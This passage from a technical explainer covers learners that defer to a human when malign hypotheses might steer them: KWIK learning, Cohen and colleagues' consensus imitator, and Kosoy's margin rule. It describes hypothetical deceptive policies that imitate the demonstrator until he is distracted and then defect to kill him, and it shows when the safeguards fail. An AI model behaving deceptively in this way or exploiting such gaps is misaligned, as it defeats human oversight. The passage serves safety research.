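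How many mistakes to permit depends on L and c, the losses from an error and a deferral, as in Chow's rule. For the spam filter, an error wastes 50 minutes and a deferral takes one. Permitting three mistakes gives the lowest upper limit on the total time lost, 3 × 50 + 67 = 217 minutes. Permitting none is best only if L is about a million times c. A confidence threshold requires a similar ratio for the same hypotheses. If they all have equal weight and all but one are malign, the malign-to-true ratio is 999,999, so L/c must be at least a million.

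This calculation assumes that every mistake is equally bad. In Christiano's case, a learner with one permitted mistake follows the majority every time, because a single dissenting hypothesis is always below the cut-off. The learner never defers and errs once, on the decision where following the majority leads to catastrophe.

Permitted mistakes are more useful when they can only be false alarms. Sayedi and colleagues study a class of rules that includes the following example. A message is dangerous if it contains at least one of an unknown set of trigger words, and there are n words in all. The learner sorts words into known triggers, known harmless words and undecided ones. If a message contains no known trigger, it proceeds as follows:

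- With no undecided words, it answers "safe".
- With exactly one undecided word, it defers, and the reply settles the status of that word.
- With two or more undecided words, it answers "dangerous". If that is wrong, all of those words are harmless.

Every mistake therefore settles at least two words and every deferral settles one, so a learner that makes M mistakes can defer at most n − 2M times. With 1,000 words, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes and deferrals in total, although there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of trigger words. It never answers "safe" for a dangerous message, because it answers "safe" only when certain. A learner that also had to avoid false alarms might need exponentially many deferrals.

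### Inductive ambiguity identification

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, took up KWIK learning in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues list "inductive ambiguity identification" among eight research problems. The aim is a learner that detects when its training data fit more than one idea of what the user wants, and asks only then.

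They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did very well, but researchers then noticed that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. If a KWIK learner considered both "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness", it would defer at the first bright picture of an American tank.

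Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. They found conformal prediction too weak because it can guarantee being right about 95 per cent of the time, but a single error might be unacceptable. KWIK learning came closer, but they noted that efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses. Part of the difficulty is storage, because listing every member of a version space can take an exponential amount of memory, as Balsubramani (2015) points out in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*.

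A learner can also ask many questions without discovering the ambiguity. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines a classifier that has learned to identify tanks by brightness and asks whether pictures of random pixels at medium brightness are tanks. The user says no, and the classifier concludes that tanks need strong sunlight. The replies narrow down the level of brightness without testing whether brightness matters.

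Taylor described a Bayesian version of the problem in a 2016 talk, published as MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*. The learner has a prior Q, but some better prior P, which it does not know, describes the world. It should perform almost as well as if it had used P. The talk assumes that for some number r, every possible rule f for labelling cases satisfies

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/r.

If P gives all its weight to the true hypothesis, this just means that w is at least 1/r. But P can be spread over many hypotheses. Suppose 99 per cent of Q consists of malign hypotheses and the other 1 per cent is a prior P that contains no malign hypotheses. Then r is 100, however little weight P gives to the truth. A guarantee that depended only on r would therefore avoid the dependence on 1/w in Christiano's case. Taylor reported only early results, which suggested that a learner could do fairly well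 and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings.

### When answers are noisy

Enumeration deletes a hypothesis after one wrong prediction, which only works if the person always gives the same answer to the same case. If the true hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 90 per cent, the person will still say "no" one time in ten, so the learner has to collect enough replies to estimate probabilities. To learn the bias of a coin with a 99 per cent chance of success, the method of Li and colleagues defers about 1,060 times to get within five percentage points and about 26,500 times to get within one.

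Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, built a KWIK learner that predicts with the Bayes mixture. It starts with K hypotheses of equal weight and sees the outcome of every round. If the permitted chance of failure is 1 per cent, it keeps a hypothesis for as long as the probability it gave to the data has never fallen below 1 per cent of the probability the mixture gave. The true hypothesis passes this test forever with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The learner defers whenever the prediction of any remaining hypothesis is too far from the mixture's. Up to a constant factor, it defers at most

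(K ÷ tolerance) × ln(K ÷ permitted chance of failure)

times, where the tolerance is the largest error it may make in a prediction, measured as a squared distance between probabilities.

This limit is again linear in the number of hypotheses. If the weights are unequal and the learner knows only that the true hypothesis has weight at least w, the limit grows as (1/w) ln(1/w). For w = 2⁻⁴⁰ that is about 3 × 10¹³, ignoring constants and the tolerance, but the limit on the mixture's expected total error is only about 28. The mixture is therefore accurate in nearly every round, and the learner defers so often because it can't tell which rounds are the exceptions.

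Lattimore and colleagues note that the worst case occurs only when a single hypothesis differs from the mixture at each step, as in Christiano's example. Their method does much better in ordinary problems. They tested it with 41 hypotheses about a coin's bias on 20,000 simulated sequences of tosses, and its error estimate shrank about as fast as standard statistical bounds for coins.

### When no hypothesis is true

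All these guarantees assume realizability. Without it, enumeration still defers at most |H| − 1 times, but its answers may be wrong. If the version space becomes empty, the learner at least finds out that the true hypothesis was missing from H. But the version space may instead shrink to a few malign hypotheses that agree on a harmful answer, and the learner then gives that answer without asking. Li and colleagues left open how to adapt KWIK learning to this situation.

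In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) proposed a version of KWIK learning in which even the best hypothesis may be somewhat inaccurate. They found that learning can become much slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of replies the learner needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even if every hypothesis is a weighted sum of them. If one hypothesis is exactly right and the replies contain no noise, the learner needs as many replies as there are features.

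Zhang and Chaudhuri studied the setting where the best hypothesis is wrong on at most l cases, and showed that the learner may need infinitely many deferrals if the designer permits fewer than l mistakes. Suppose H has a single member, which is right in every case but one, and every reply the learner gets when it defers agrees with that hypothesis. The learner never finds out where the exception is, so any new case it answers without asking could be the exception. To be sure of making no mistakes, it has to defer on every new case forever. Choosing at random when to defer does not remove the problem.

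If the designer permits at least l mistakes, the limit is finite again, but higher. With a million hypotheses, one exception and two permitted mistakes, Zhang and Chaudhuri's formula gives a limit of about 8,150 deferrals and mistakes combined, compared with 181 when H includes the truth.

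## Deferring when the leading hypotheses disagree

Enumeration needs a finite set of hypotheses and a person who always gives the same answer to the same case. Cohen and colleagues designed their imitator for infinitely many hypotheses and for a demonstrator whose choices are partly random. Only the leading hypotheses can make the imitator query, and if they disagree slightly about probabilities, it queries only occasionally.

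### How the imitator decides

In every round, the imitator ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and works down from the heaviest. It admits a hypothesis H to its top set if

posterior weight of H ≥ α × (combined posterior weight of H and all hypotheses ranked above it).

The consensus threshold α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. Suppose five hypotheses have weights of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 per cent, and α is 0.1. The third hypothesis qualifies for the top set because 15 is about 16 per cent of 50 + 30 + 15. The fourth does not, because 4 is about 4 per cent of 50 + 30 + 15 + 4. If α were 0.01, all five would qualify. The heaviest hypothesis always qualifies, so the top set is never empty. It also never has more than 1/α members, even if the learner considers infinitely many hypotheses.

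The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any member of the top set gives it, an idea Cohen and Hutter had already used in a pessimistic agent that pursues rewards. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the imitator queries with the leftover probability, θ. For example, suppose an imitator answers a sales representative's email, and its top set contains only the true hypothesis and a malign one:

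| Action | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a brochure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Suggest a call | 49% | 40% | 40% |
| Offer a ruinous discount | 1% | 10% | 1% |
| Query the demonstrator | – | – | 9% |

The malign hypothesis would make the discount ten times as likely, but taking the minimum keeps the imitator's own probability of offering it at 1 per cent. The demonstrator may also offer the discount when queried, which adds 0.09 percentage points (9 per cent of 1 per cent), for a total of 1.09 per cent. In general, while the true hypothesis is in the top set, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge.

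If all hypotheses are deterministic, θ is always 0 or 1. The imitator acts alone only when every hypothesis in the top set predicts the same action, so as long as the top set includes the truth, events unfold as they would have under the demonstrator. In the earlier example with odds of 1,024 to 1, the true hypothesis has 1/1,025 of the weight at round 1,001. If α is at most 1/1,025, the top set includes both hypotheses. Because they predict different actions, every minimum is zero and the imitator is certain to query. But an α of 0.001, which is slightly above 1/1,025, would exclude the truth, and the imitator would take the harmful action.

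Malign hypotheses that each have less weight than the truth can't remove it from the top set, however many there are. Suppose a million of them each have a tenth of the truth's weight. Together they outweigh it by 100,000 to 1, so if they all recommend the same harmful action, a learner with a 99 per cent confidence threshold accepts that action. The imitator, however, ranks the truth first, so the truth is in its top set for every α.

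### Keeping the truth in the top set

A demonstrator whose choices are partly random will sometimes happen to do what a false hypothesis considered more likely, and the truth then loses weight. Cohen and colleagues show that it is unlikely to lose very much:

probability that the truth is in the top set in every round ≥ 1 − α/w.

If α is a thousandth of w, this is 99.9 per cent.

The proof tracks the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w and never rises on average. Suppose the true hypothesis gives two actions equal chances, a false one gives them 90 and 10 per cent, and each hypothesis has half the weight. The inverse starts at 2. It rises to 2.8 if the demonstrator takes the first action and falls to 1.2 if the demonstrator takes the second. Both are equally likely, so the average is still 2. The truth can drop out of the top set only if its weight falls to α or below,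 which requires the inverse to reach 1/α. Because the inverse is never negative, starts at 1/w and never rises on average, it reaches 1/α with probability at most α/w.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the inverse of the truth's weight to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. They also give an example in which the truth's weight does fall this far this often. The true hypothesis gives the first observation a small probability, say 1 per cent, while a rival with much more weight gives it a probability of 100 per cent, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. There is then a 1 per cent chance that the truth's weight drops to about a hundredth of its starting value and never recovers.

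In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked whether malign hypotheses could all predict perfectly until the truth was no longer considered, and then defect at once. Cohen replied that this would never happen if α is low enough, and would happen soon if α is too high. Malign hypotheses do not gain weight relative to the truth by predicting perfectly for longer.

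### The limit on queries

An imitator that always queried would copy the demonstrator perfectly without saving any work. Cohen and colleagues therefore also prove a limit on queries. If θₜ is the query probability in round t and |A| is the number of available actions, then

expected value of θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + … ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The right-hand side is called s below. Because the theorem limits the sum of the cubes, it allows infinitely many queries as long as they become rarer. If θₜ were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to only about 2.6, but the imitator would make about 2,000 queries in the first million rounds and 63,000 in the first billion. The theorem does imply that

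expected queries in the first t rounds ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3).

This bound is informative only once t exceeds s, because until then it is larger than the number of rounds. If all hypotheses are deterministic, θ³ = θ, so s bounds the expected total number of queries.

The proof shows where each factor in s comes from:

- The weighted average of the n heaviest hypotheses has a total expected squared error of at most 6/w + 3. This resembles the limit for MAP prediction, not the much lower one for the full mixture.
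- The prediction of the nth hypothesis follows from the difference between the averages of the top n and the top n − 1. The nth hypothesis may have as little as a share α of the weight in the first average, so this step can multiply errors by 1/α and squared errors by 1/α².
- The top set can have up to 1/α members, which adds a third factor of 1/α.
- Adding up the missing probability over all actions contributes the factor |A|.

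This gives a limit on the squares of the query probability θ. The imitator gets evidence only when it queries, so each square is multiplied by another θ, and the limit becomes one on cubes.

The limit s depends on w through α as well as through the factor 1/w, because α must be below w. If α is a thousandth of w, then α⁻³ is 10⁹/w³, and s is about 24 × 10⁹ × |A|/w⁴. Making w ten times smaller therefore raises the limit 10,000-fold rather than tenfold. With two actions and w = 2⁻⁴⁰, s is about 7 × 10⁵⁸, while enumeration over all hypotheses at least as heavy as the truth defers at most about 10¹² times. Cohen and colleagues call this fourth-power dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

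For deterministic hypotheses, counting gives a much lower limit on the number of queries, provided that α is at most w. Each query eliminates at least one member of the top set. Members ranked below the truth have at least α times its weight, so their prior weights were at least αw, and members ranked above the truth had more. Since prior weights add up to at most one, there can be at most 1/(αw) queries, or about 10²⁷ for the same figures. This is still far more than enumeration needs. As heavy hypotheses are eliminated, the weight needed to enter the top set falls, and eventually hypotheses much lighter than the truth can cause queries too.

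Cohen argued that a limit on the frequency of queries still leaves the imitator protected later on, when it rarely asks, because any disagreement in the top set raises the query probability in that same round. If malign hypotheses behave well for a long time, the imitator has no reason to query during that time.

### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The limit of 1 + θ applies to a single action, but what matters to a designer is usually an event that takes many rounds, such as the loss of a client. Let B be an event within the first t rounds, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator acted throughout. Cohen and colleagues assume that neither the surroundings nor the demonstrator reacts differently to an action depending on who took it. Writing x for t²s/(27p), they prove that

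probability that B happens and the truth stays in the top set ≤ t²s ÷ (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³.

Calculating the total probability of B requires adding α/w, the largest possible chance that the truth drops out. Unlike earlier results for imitators, this one doesn't assume a limit on how bad an outcome could be, because it concerns only how likely the outcome is.

The bound approaches zero as p does, but extremely slowly. Multiplying the factor 1 + θ over all rounds gives a good bound if the imitator queries about as often as expected, but the proof must also allow for unlikely events in which it queries far more often. The resulting bound can be below 100 per cent only if p is less than e^(−K), where K = s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) is the upper bound on expected queries in t rounds. If K is 1,000, the theorem can constrain only events with a probability below about 10⁻⁴³⁴ under the demonstrator.

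In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked about a stronger guarantee, under which a catastrophe would be at most slightly more likely than if the demonstrator acted alone. Cohen thought the method could achieve this but had not proved it, and was 75 per cent confident that the gap was due to the proof technique rather than the algorithm.

### A test with three fussy clients

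Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. A client asks for a recommendation in three-eighths of all rounds, and nothing happens in the rest. The agent answers with four yes-or-no choices: whether the restaurant should have many vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and a photogenic setting. For each feature, each client wants a "yes" with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the agent knows these probabilities by intuition. The imitator has to learn all 12 of them, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses, all with the same prior weight.

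A client quits as soon as another set of figures explains the recommendations made so far over 100 times as well as the right set does. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after a single restaurant without a star.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries per run of 2¹⁵ = 32,768 rounds, across 20 runs with different random seeds, and no client quit. Clients ask for about 12,300 recommendations in that many rounds, so the imitator handled about 96 per cent of requests alone.

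At the start, all 531,441 hypotheses are in the top set. For every feature, some of them rule out a "no", so the only recommendation with a minimum probability above zero is "yes" for all four features. That minimum is 1/81, so the imitator queries with a probability of 80/81 at the first request. It was still cautious after 1,000 rounds of one run, when the heaviest hypothesis gave one recommendation for the second client a probability of 22 per cent, but another hypothesis in the top set gave it only 11 per cent, so the imitator used 11 per cent.

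The guarantee that the truth stays in the top set is very strong here, because α/w is about 5 in a billion. The limit on queries, however, is useless. There are 17 actions (16 combinations of choices, plus doing nothing), so s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the limit on expected queries in 32,768 rounds is about 6 × 10¹⁹. The limit would rule nothing out until after 2 × 10⁵⁰ rounds. For the same reason, the theorem on unlikely events is useful only if the chance of losing a client under the real agent is below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹).

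A rough calculation comes much closer to the observed number. A false hypothesis drops out of the top set when its weight is about 10¹⁴ times smaller than the truth's, which takes 47 bits of evidence. The hardest figures to tell apart are 1/3 and 2/3, and each reply provides a third of a bit on average for distinguishing them. The imitator therefore needs about 140 replies per client, or 420 in all. If this is right, the number of queries in the simulation grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so an α of 10⁻⁹ would have reduced it by about a third. The theorem's limit grows much faster, with the cube of 1/α.

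However, none of the 531,441 hypotheses is malign. Each false one is wrong about some client from the start, and every reply is evidence against many of them at once, as Cohen expects of ordinary hypotheses. The simulation therefore can't show how many queries malign hypotheses would cause.

### Ten billion equally likely policies

Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which the imitator fails in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. His example has 10¹⁰ policies with equal prior weight. One is the demonstrator's, and each of the others plans ahead for a goal of its own. The demonstrator keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it does anything unexpected. The false policies therefore all recommend what the demonstrator would do until the demonstrator is distracted, and then they all recommend killing the demonstrator.

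Before that moment, all policies still have equal weight. The nth-ranked policy has 1/n of the combined weight of the top n policies, so it qualifies for the top set if n is at most 1/α. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set contains 10,000 policies. The imitator breaks ties arbitrarily, and if it does so at random, the chance that the true policy is among the 10,000 is one in a million. If the true policy is left out, the top set is unanimous and the imitator kills the demonstrator. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the top set contains all 10¹⁰ policies, and the true one disagrees with the rest, so the imitator queries. A single reply then eliminates every false policy.

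Here w is 10⁻¹⁰. If two actions are available, the theorems give these figures:

| α | Policies in the top set | Chance that the truth is among them | Guaranteed chance (1 − α/w) | Limit on queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.0001% | none | 5 × 10²³ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 1% | none | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | all | 100% | none | 5 × 10⁴¹ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | all | 100% | 90% | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |
| 10⁻¹² | all | 100% | 99% | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |
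| 10⁻¹³ | all | 100% | 99.9% | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

Both theorems give pessimistic bounds here. Holtman's policies are deterministic, so the true policy never loses weight by chance, and α = 10⁻¹⁰ is already low enough. Enumeration also limits the imitator to 10¹⁰ − 1 queries, a number it would approach only if the false policies defected in different rounds.

If α is too high, eliminating false policies later doesn't help. Holtman pointed out that after the demonstrator has been killed, the policies start to disagree and the imitator queries the dead demonstrator. Each query returns "no action", so the imitator gradually learns to do nothing, which formally counts as converging on the demonstrator's behaviour.

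Holtman accepted that the method works in this example if α is below 10⁻¹⁰. A designer who chose a higher α to speed up learning would have to give the true policy more prior weight than the treacherous ones, and Holtman was not convinced that anyone knew how to do that.

### Choosing α without knowing w

Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. Lowering α by another factor of ten makes the truth ten times less likely to ever drop out, but multiplies s by 1,000. They admit they have no general guidance on estimating w, since it depends entirely on the prior.

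Under the universal prior, the designer has to guess the length of the shortest program that describes the demonstrator. If the guess is ten bits too short, the designer overestimates w by a factor of 1,024. Setting α to a thousandth of that estimate then puts it slightly above the true w, and the guarantee no longer holds. Guessing ten bits too many is safe, but it makes α 1,024 times lower than necessary and raises s about a billionfold. The program may be a trillion bits long, so an estimate accurate to ten bits is hardly realistic, and a careful designer would need a far larger margin.

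The designer can raise the truth's weight by letting the demonstrator act for the first N rounds. The weight after those rounds then replaces w in the theorems. If half of the remaining weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict the wrong action in each round, the truth's weight doubles every round, so 30 rounds would raise it from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰. If α rises in proportion, s falls by a factor of 2¹²⁰, or about 10³⁶. Any malign hypothesis that errs during this period drops out without doing harm. But Cohen and colleagues note that the method hardly helps if the hypotheses nearly all agree and only one errs in each round, because the truth then gains very little weight each round.

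The benefit of this is limited, because malign hypotheses that don't deviate from the truth until after the N rounds keep the truth's share of the weight at or below 1/(1 + m/w). With a malign-to-true ratio of 1,024, two actions and α at a thousandth of the truth's new weight, s is about 5 × 10²². That is far below 7 × 10⁵⁸, but s still grows with the fourth power of the ratio, so a hundred-bit malign advantage would make it about 10¹³¹. The designer would also have to know the ratio to choose α, since α must now be below 1/(1 + m/w).

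### Later versions of the rule

Bengio and colleagues use the same top set to block dangerous actions. Their system calculates the probability that an action will cause harm under each hypothesis in the top set, and rejects the action if the highest estimate exceeds a threshold. As long as the truth is in the top set, the real probability of harm can't be higher than that estimate. The guarantee about the top set still applies, but the limit on queries doesn't, because the system rejects actions without asking anyone. The first open problem they list is how to limit the system's excessive caution, and they suggest that a mentor might help.

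In their experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose average rewards depend on a hidden setting with 1,024 possible values. The episode ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. With α close to 1, the system rarely rejected an option, and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost every option when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions but little reward. Values in between gave results similar to those of a system that averages the hypotheses' estimates of harm.

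At high values of α, the highest estimate in the top set matched or exceeded the real probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the less dangerous options. For options with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies the minimum to a few separate AI models, so it needs no prior. In the simplest version, the system draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives that answer, divided by the models' average probability for it. The system therefore outputs each answer with exactly that lowest probability and abstains the rest of the time, just as the imitator queries. This version is safe as long as one of the models is safe, but a single bad model can make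 it abstain every time.

To prevent that, the system can average several of the lowest probabilities and make more than one attempt. If two of three models are safe and their probabilities overlap by at least 20 per cent, all ten attempts fail at most 35 per cent of the time. The risk of an unsafe answer is then at most ten times the average risk of the two safest models. But the guarantee against constant abstention requires a majority of safe models, and a prior dominated by malign hypotheses has no comparable majority. Even safe language models may overlap very little when they write long answers.

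*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling becomes much less secure if an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes tracking acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and using these to identify unsafe models and exclude them from the decision. Such a system would have no basis for excluding a malign model before that model's first error.

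## Deferring when malign hypotheses could have tipped the balance

Enumeration defers whenever a surviving hypothesis disagrees, even one that is inaccurate rather than malign. The imitator of Cohen and colleagues considers fewer hypotheses, but its limit on queries doesn't depend on how many of them are malign. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Vanessa Kosoy replied to Christiano's case of N decisions by sketching a rule that does account for malign hypotheses. The designer supplies an upper bound ε on their total prior weight, and the learner asks for help only when that much weight could have changed its answer.

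### The rule

The learner answers yes-or-no questions. Before it starts, it discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. In each round, it takes the hypotheses that no observation has contradicted and computes p₁, the total prior weight of those that predict "yes", and p₀, the total prior weight of those that predict "no".

- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, it answers "yes".
- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, it answers "no".
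- Otherwise it queries.

Suppose an assistant decides whether to grant refunds, and ε is 0.05:

| Weight for "yes" | Weight for "no" | After taking 0.05 from "yes" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 against 0.12 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 against 0.16 | Query |
| 0.04 | 0 | – | Yes |

In the last row, malign hypotheses could hold almost all of the remaining 0.04. The answer is still right, because the surviving hypotheses always include the true one and none of them predicts "no".

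The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises over time. If P is the total weight that data have not yet eliminated, a lead of more than ε means that the favoured answer has more than ½ + ε/(2P) of that weight. For ε = 2⁻²⁰, which is about one in a million, the learner needs the following confidence:

| Weight remaining (P) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00005% |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 50.05% |
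| 2⁻¹⁹ | 75% |
| 2⁻²⁰ or less | 100% |

A learner should become more cautious as it learns. Data eliminate ordinary wrong hypotheses first, while malign ones survive by predicting correctly, so the share of the remaining weight that malign hypotheses could hold grows. So a fixed threshold of 99 per cent is far stricter than necessary at the start and too lax by the end.

In the earlier example, the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a malign one has 2⁻³⁰. If δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ and ε = 2⁻³⁰, the harmful answer in round 1,001 leads by 2⁻³⁰ − 2⁻⁴⁰, which is just below ε. The learner therefore queries, and the reply eliminates the malign hypothesis.

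### What the rule assumes

Kosoy's sketch makes three simplifying assumptions:

- There are only two possible answers.
- Every hypothesis is deterministic.
- A predictor gives the answer with the most weight behind it. If it chose at random in proportion to weight, malign hypotheses with 0.1 per cent of the weight would still determine about one answer in 1,000.

It also makes four assumptions about safety:

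- The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, and the designer knows δ.
- Malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, and the designer knows ε.
- Any predictor that uses only non-malign hypotheses from the prior is safe.
- Replacing an answer with a query never makes safe behaviour unsafe.

Kosoy concedes that finding δ and ε is not easy, but expects any alignment method to need parameters of this kind. Setting ε too low is much worse than setting it too high. If the designer in the example set ε to 2⁻³¹, one bit too low, the harmful answer's lead would exceed ε and the learner would give that answer. Setting ε one bit too high only doubles the main part of the query limit derived below.

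Discarding hypotheses with weight below δ removes any malign ones among them, however many there are. If ε were smaller than δ, this step alone would remove every malign hypothesis.

The assumption about non-malign predictors permits ordinary mistakes. If an inaccurate but harmless group of hypotheses has half the prior weight and the truth has only δ = 2⁻³⁰, the learner follows the group. If it sees the right answer after every round, it makes fewer than log₂(1/δ) = 30 such mistakes, as with majority voting. If it sees the right answer only when it queries, it may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Kosoy finds it plausible that such mistakes are safe, but would like a formal justification.

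Sayedi and colleagues' learner also ignores minorities of hypotheses with little weight, but the one mistake it is allowed may be catastrophic. Kosoy's learner makes only the mistakes that its non-malign hypotheses would have made on their own. Whether those mistakes could be catastrophic depends entirely on this assumption.

Kosoy also questioned the assumption about queries. Christiano worried that many aligned systems might all stop and wait at the same time. Kosoy replied that people could at first avoid depending on trillions of such machines and start with a single AI project that works out how to organise the world.

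### Why a lead of more than ε is enough

Kosoy left the central step of the safety argument implicit, and Cohen stated it in reply. Malign hypotheses can shift the balance by at most ε, so any lead larger than ε would remain without them.

To prove this, let m₁ and m₀ be the malign parts of p₁ and p₀. The learner doesn't know either of them, but it knows that m₁ + m₀ ≤ ε. This stays true in every round, because an observation either eliminates a deterministic hypothesis or leaves its prior weight in the total unchanged. If p₁ > p₀ + ε, then

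p₁ − m₁ ≥ p₁ − ε > p₀ ≥ p₀ − m₀.

The left and right sides are the non-malign weights for "yes" and "no", so the non-malign hypotheses alone would also have answered "yes". By assumption, a predictor that uses only those hypotheses is safe, and adding queries keeps it safe. If the learner answers because one side is empty, the true hypothesis supports the answer, so the answer is correct.

A smaller margin would not give this guarantee. In the second row of the refund table, "yes" leads by 0.04, but "no" might lead by 0.01 among the non-malign hypotheses. The learner can't rule this out because it doesn't know which hypotheses are malign.

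The argument also works for more than two answers. If the heaviest answer leads each of the others by more than ε, removing the malign hypotheses can't change which answer is heaviest.

### Counting the queries

The learner queries only when the two sides differ by at most ε. The heavier side then has at most (P + ε)/2 of the weight. The reply eliminates one side completely, so the weight that remains is at most (P + ε)/2. Subtracting ε from both sides gives

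new P − ε ≤ (old P − ε)/2.

Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which P exceeds ε. Suppose δ = 2⁻³⁰ and ε = 2⁻²⁰. The excess is less than 1 at the start, so after 20 queries it is below 2⁻²⁰ and P is less than 2ε. So far the learner has needed only about log₂(1/ε) queries, because large groups of hypotheses have dropped out together.

After that, a reply may eliminate only one hypothesis. Ten more queries bring the excess below 2⁻³⁰, which is δ, so P is then less than ε + δ. Each survivor weighs at least δ, so at most 1 + ε/δ = 1,025 of them can remain, including the truth. Every further query eliminates at least one of the 1,024 others. The total is therefore at most

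log₂(1/δ) + ε/δ = 30 + 1,024 = 1,054 queries.

Kosoy's estimate is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ, which gives 20 plus about 1,000 queries. Enumeration over the same hypotheses could take more than a billion. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles how many queries are needed for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. He had earlier conceded that a rule might avoid needing 1/w queries by using some other feature of the hypotheses, and ε is such a feature.

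With δ = 2⁻⁴⁰ and ε = 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 1,064 queries, compared with a count of about 10²⁷ for the deterministic imitator when the truth has the same weight. However, the imitator does not require a bound on malign weight or the assumption that ordinary mistakes are safe.

If the truth's weight w exceeds ε, the linear term disappears. P never falls below w, so its excess over ε is always at least w − ε, and the learner can make at most log₂(1/(w − ε)) queries. If w is at least 2ε and ε = 2⁻²⁰, that is at most 20 queries, even if a cautious designer has set δ a thousand times too low. In that case, light malign hypotheses cannot reduce P's excess over ε below ε, however often they dissent.

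The linear term matters when malign hypotheses outweigh the truth. Cohen thought it was acceptable for the number of queries to grow linearly with ε/δ, the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the truth's. Christiano disagreed, because he gave significant probability to this ratio being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. At 2¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ queries, which would take about three trillion times the age of the universe to answer at one per second.

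The logarithmic term can also become large. If δ is 2^(−10¹⁴), Christiano's estimate for a model of a human, then log₂(1/δ) is 10¹⁴. Giving that many yes-or-no answers at one per second would take about three million years. However, a paragraph of text can convey much more information than a yes-or-no answer, as in Cohen's argument about ordinary hypotheses.

### When malign hypotheses dominate the prior

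A lead can never be larger than P. Once ε is at least P, the learner can therefore answer only when one side is empty, and the rule becomes the unanimity rule used in enumeration. For δ = 2⁻³⁰, the limit rises with ε as follows:

| ε | ε/δ | Limit on queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁵ | 32 | 62 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1,024 | 1,054 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1,048,576 | about 1.05 million |
| 0.5 | about 537 million | about 537 million |
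| 0.99 | about 1.06 billion | about 1.06 billion |

The limit for enumeration is about 1.07 billion, so knowing that 1 per cent of the prior is free of malign hypotheses saves only about 1 per cent of the queries. With ε = 0.99, the learner can initially ignore dissenting hypotheses with less than half a per cent of the weight. Once data have eliminated 1 per cent of the prior, it can't ignore any of them.

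Christiano's case of N decisions is an extreme version of this. All hypotheses but one are malign, so ε must be at least (N − 1)/N. On the first decision, the majority's weight exceeds that of the one disagreeing hypothesis by (N − 2)/N. This is below ε, so the learner queries. After the first deletion, P is at most ε, so the learner continues to query whenever the hypotheses disagree.

If ε is small, the same thing happens late in learning. When only the truth and the malign hypotheses remain, P is w + m. If m is close to ε and w is close to δ, P barely exceeds ε, and even one dissenting hypothesis can reduce the lead below the margin. The learner then needs nearly all the remaining hypotheses to agree, but there are only about ε/δ of them rather than 1/δ.

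No other rule could eliminate these deferrals without further information, because the predictions of the surviving hypotheses may form Christiano's case. To reduce the deferrals further, the designer must lower the ratio or have reason to believe that malign hypotheses err together.

### Consulting more than one hypothesis

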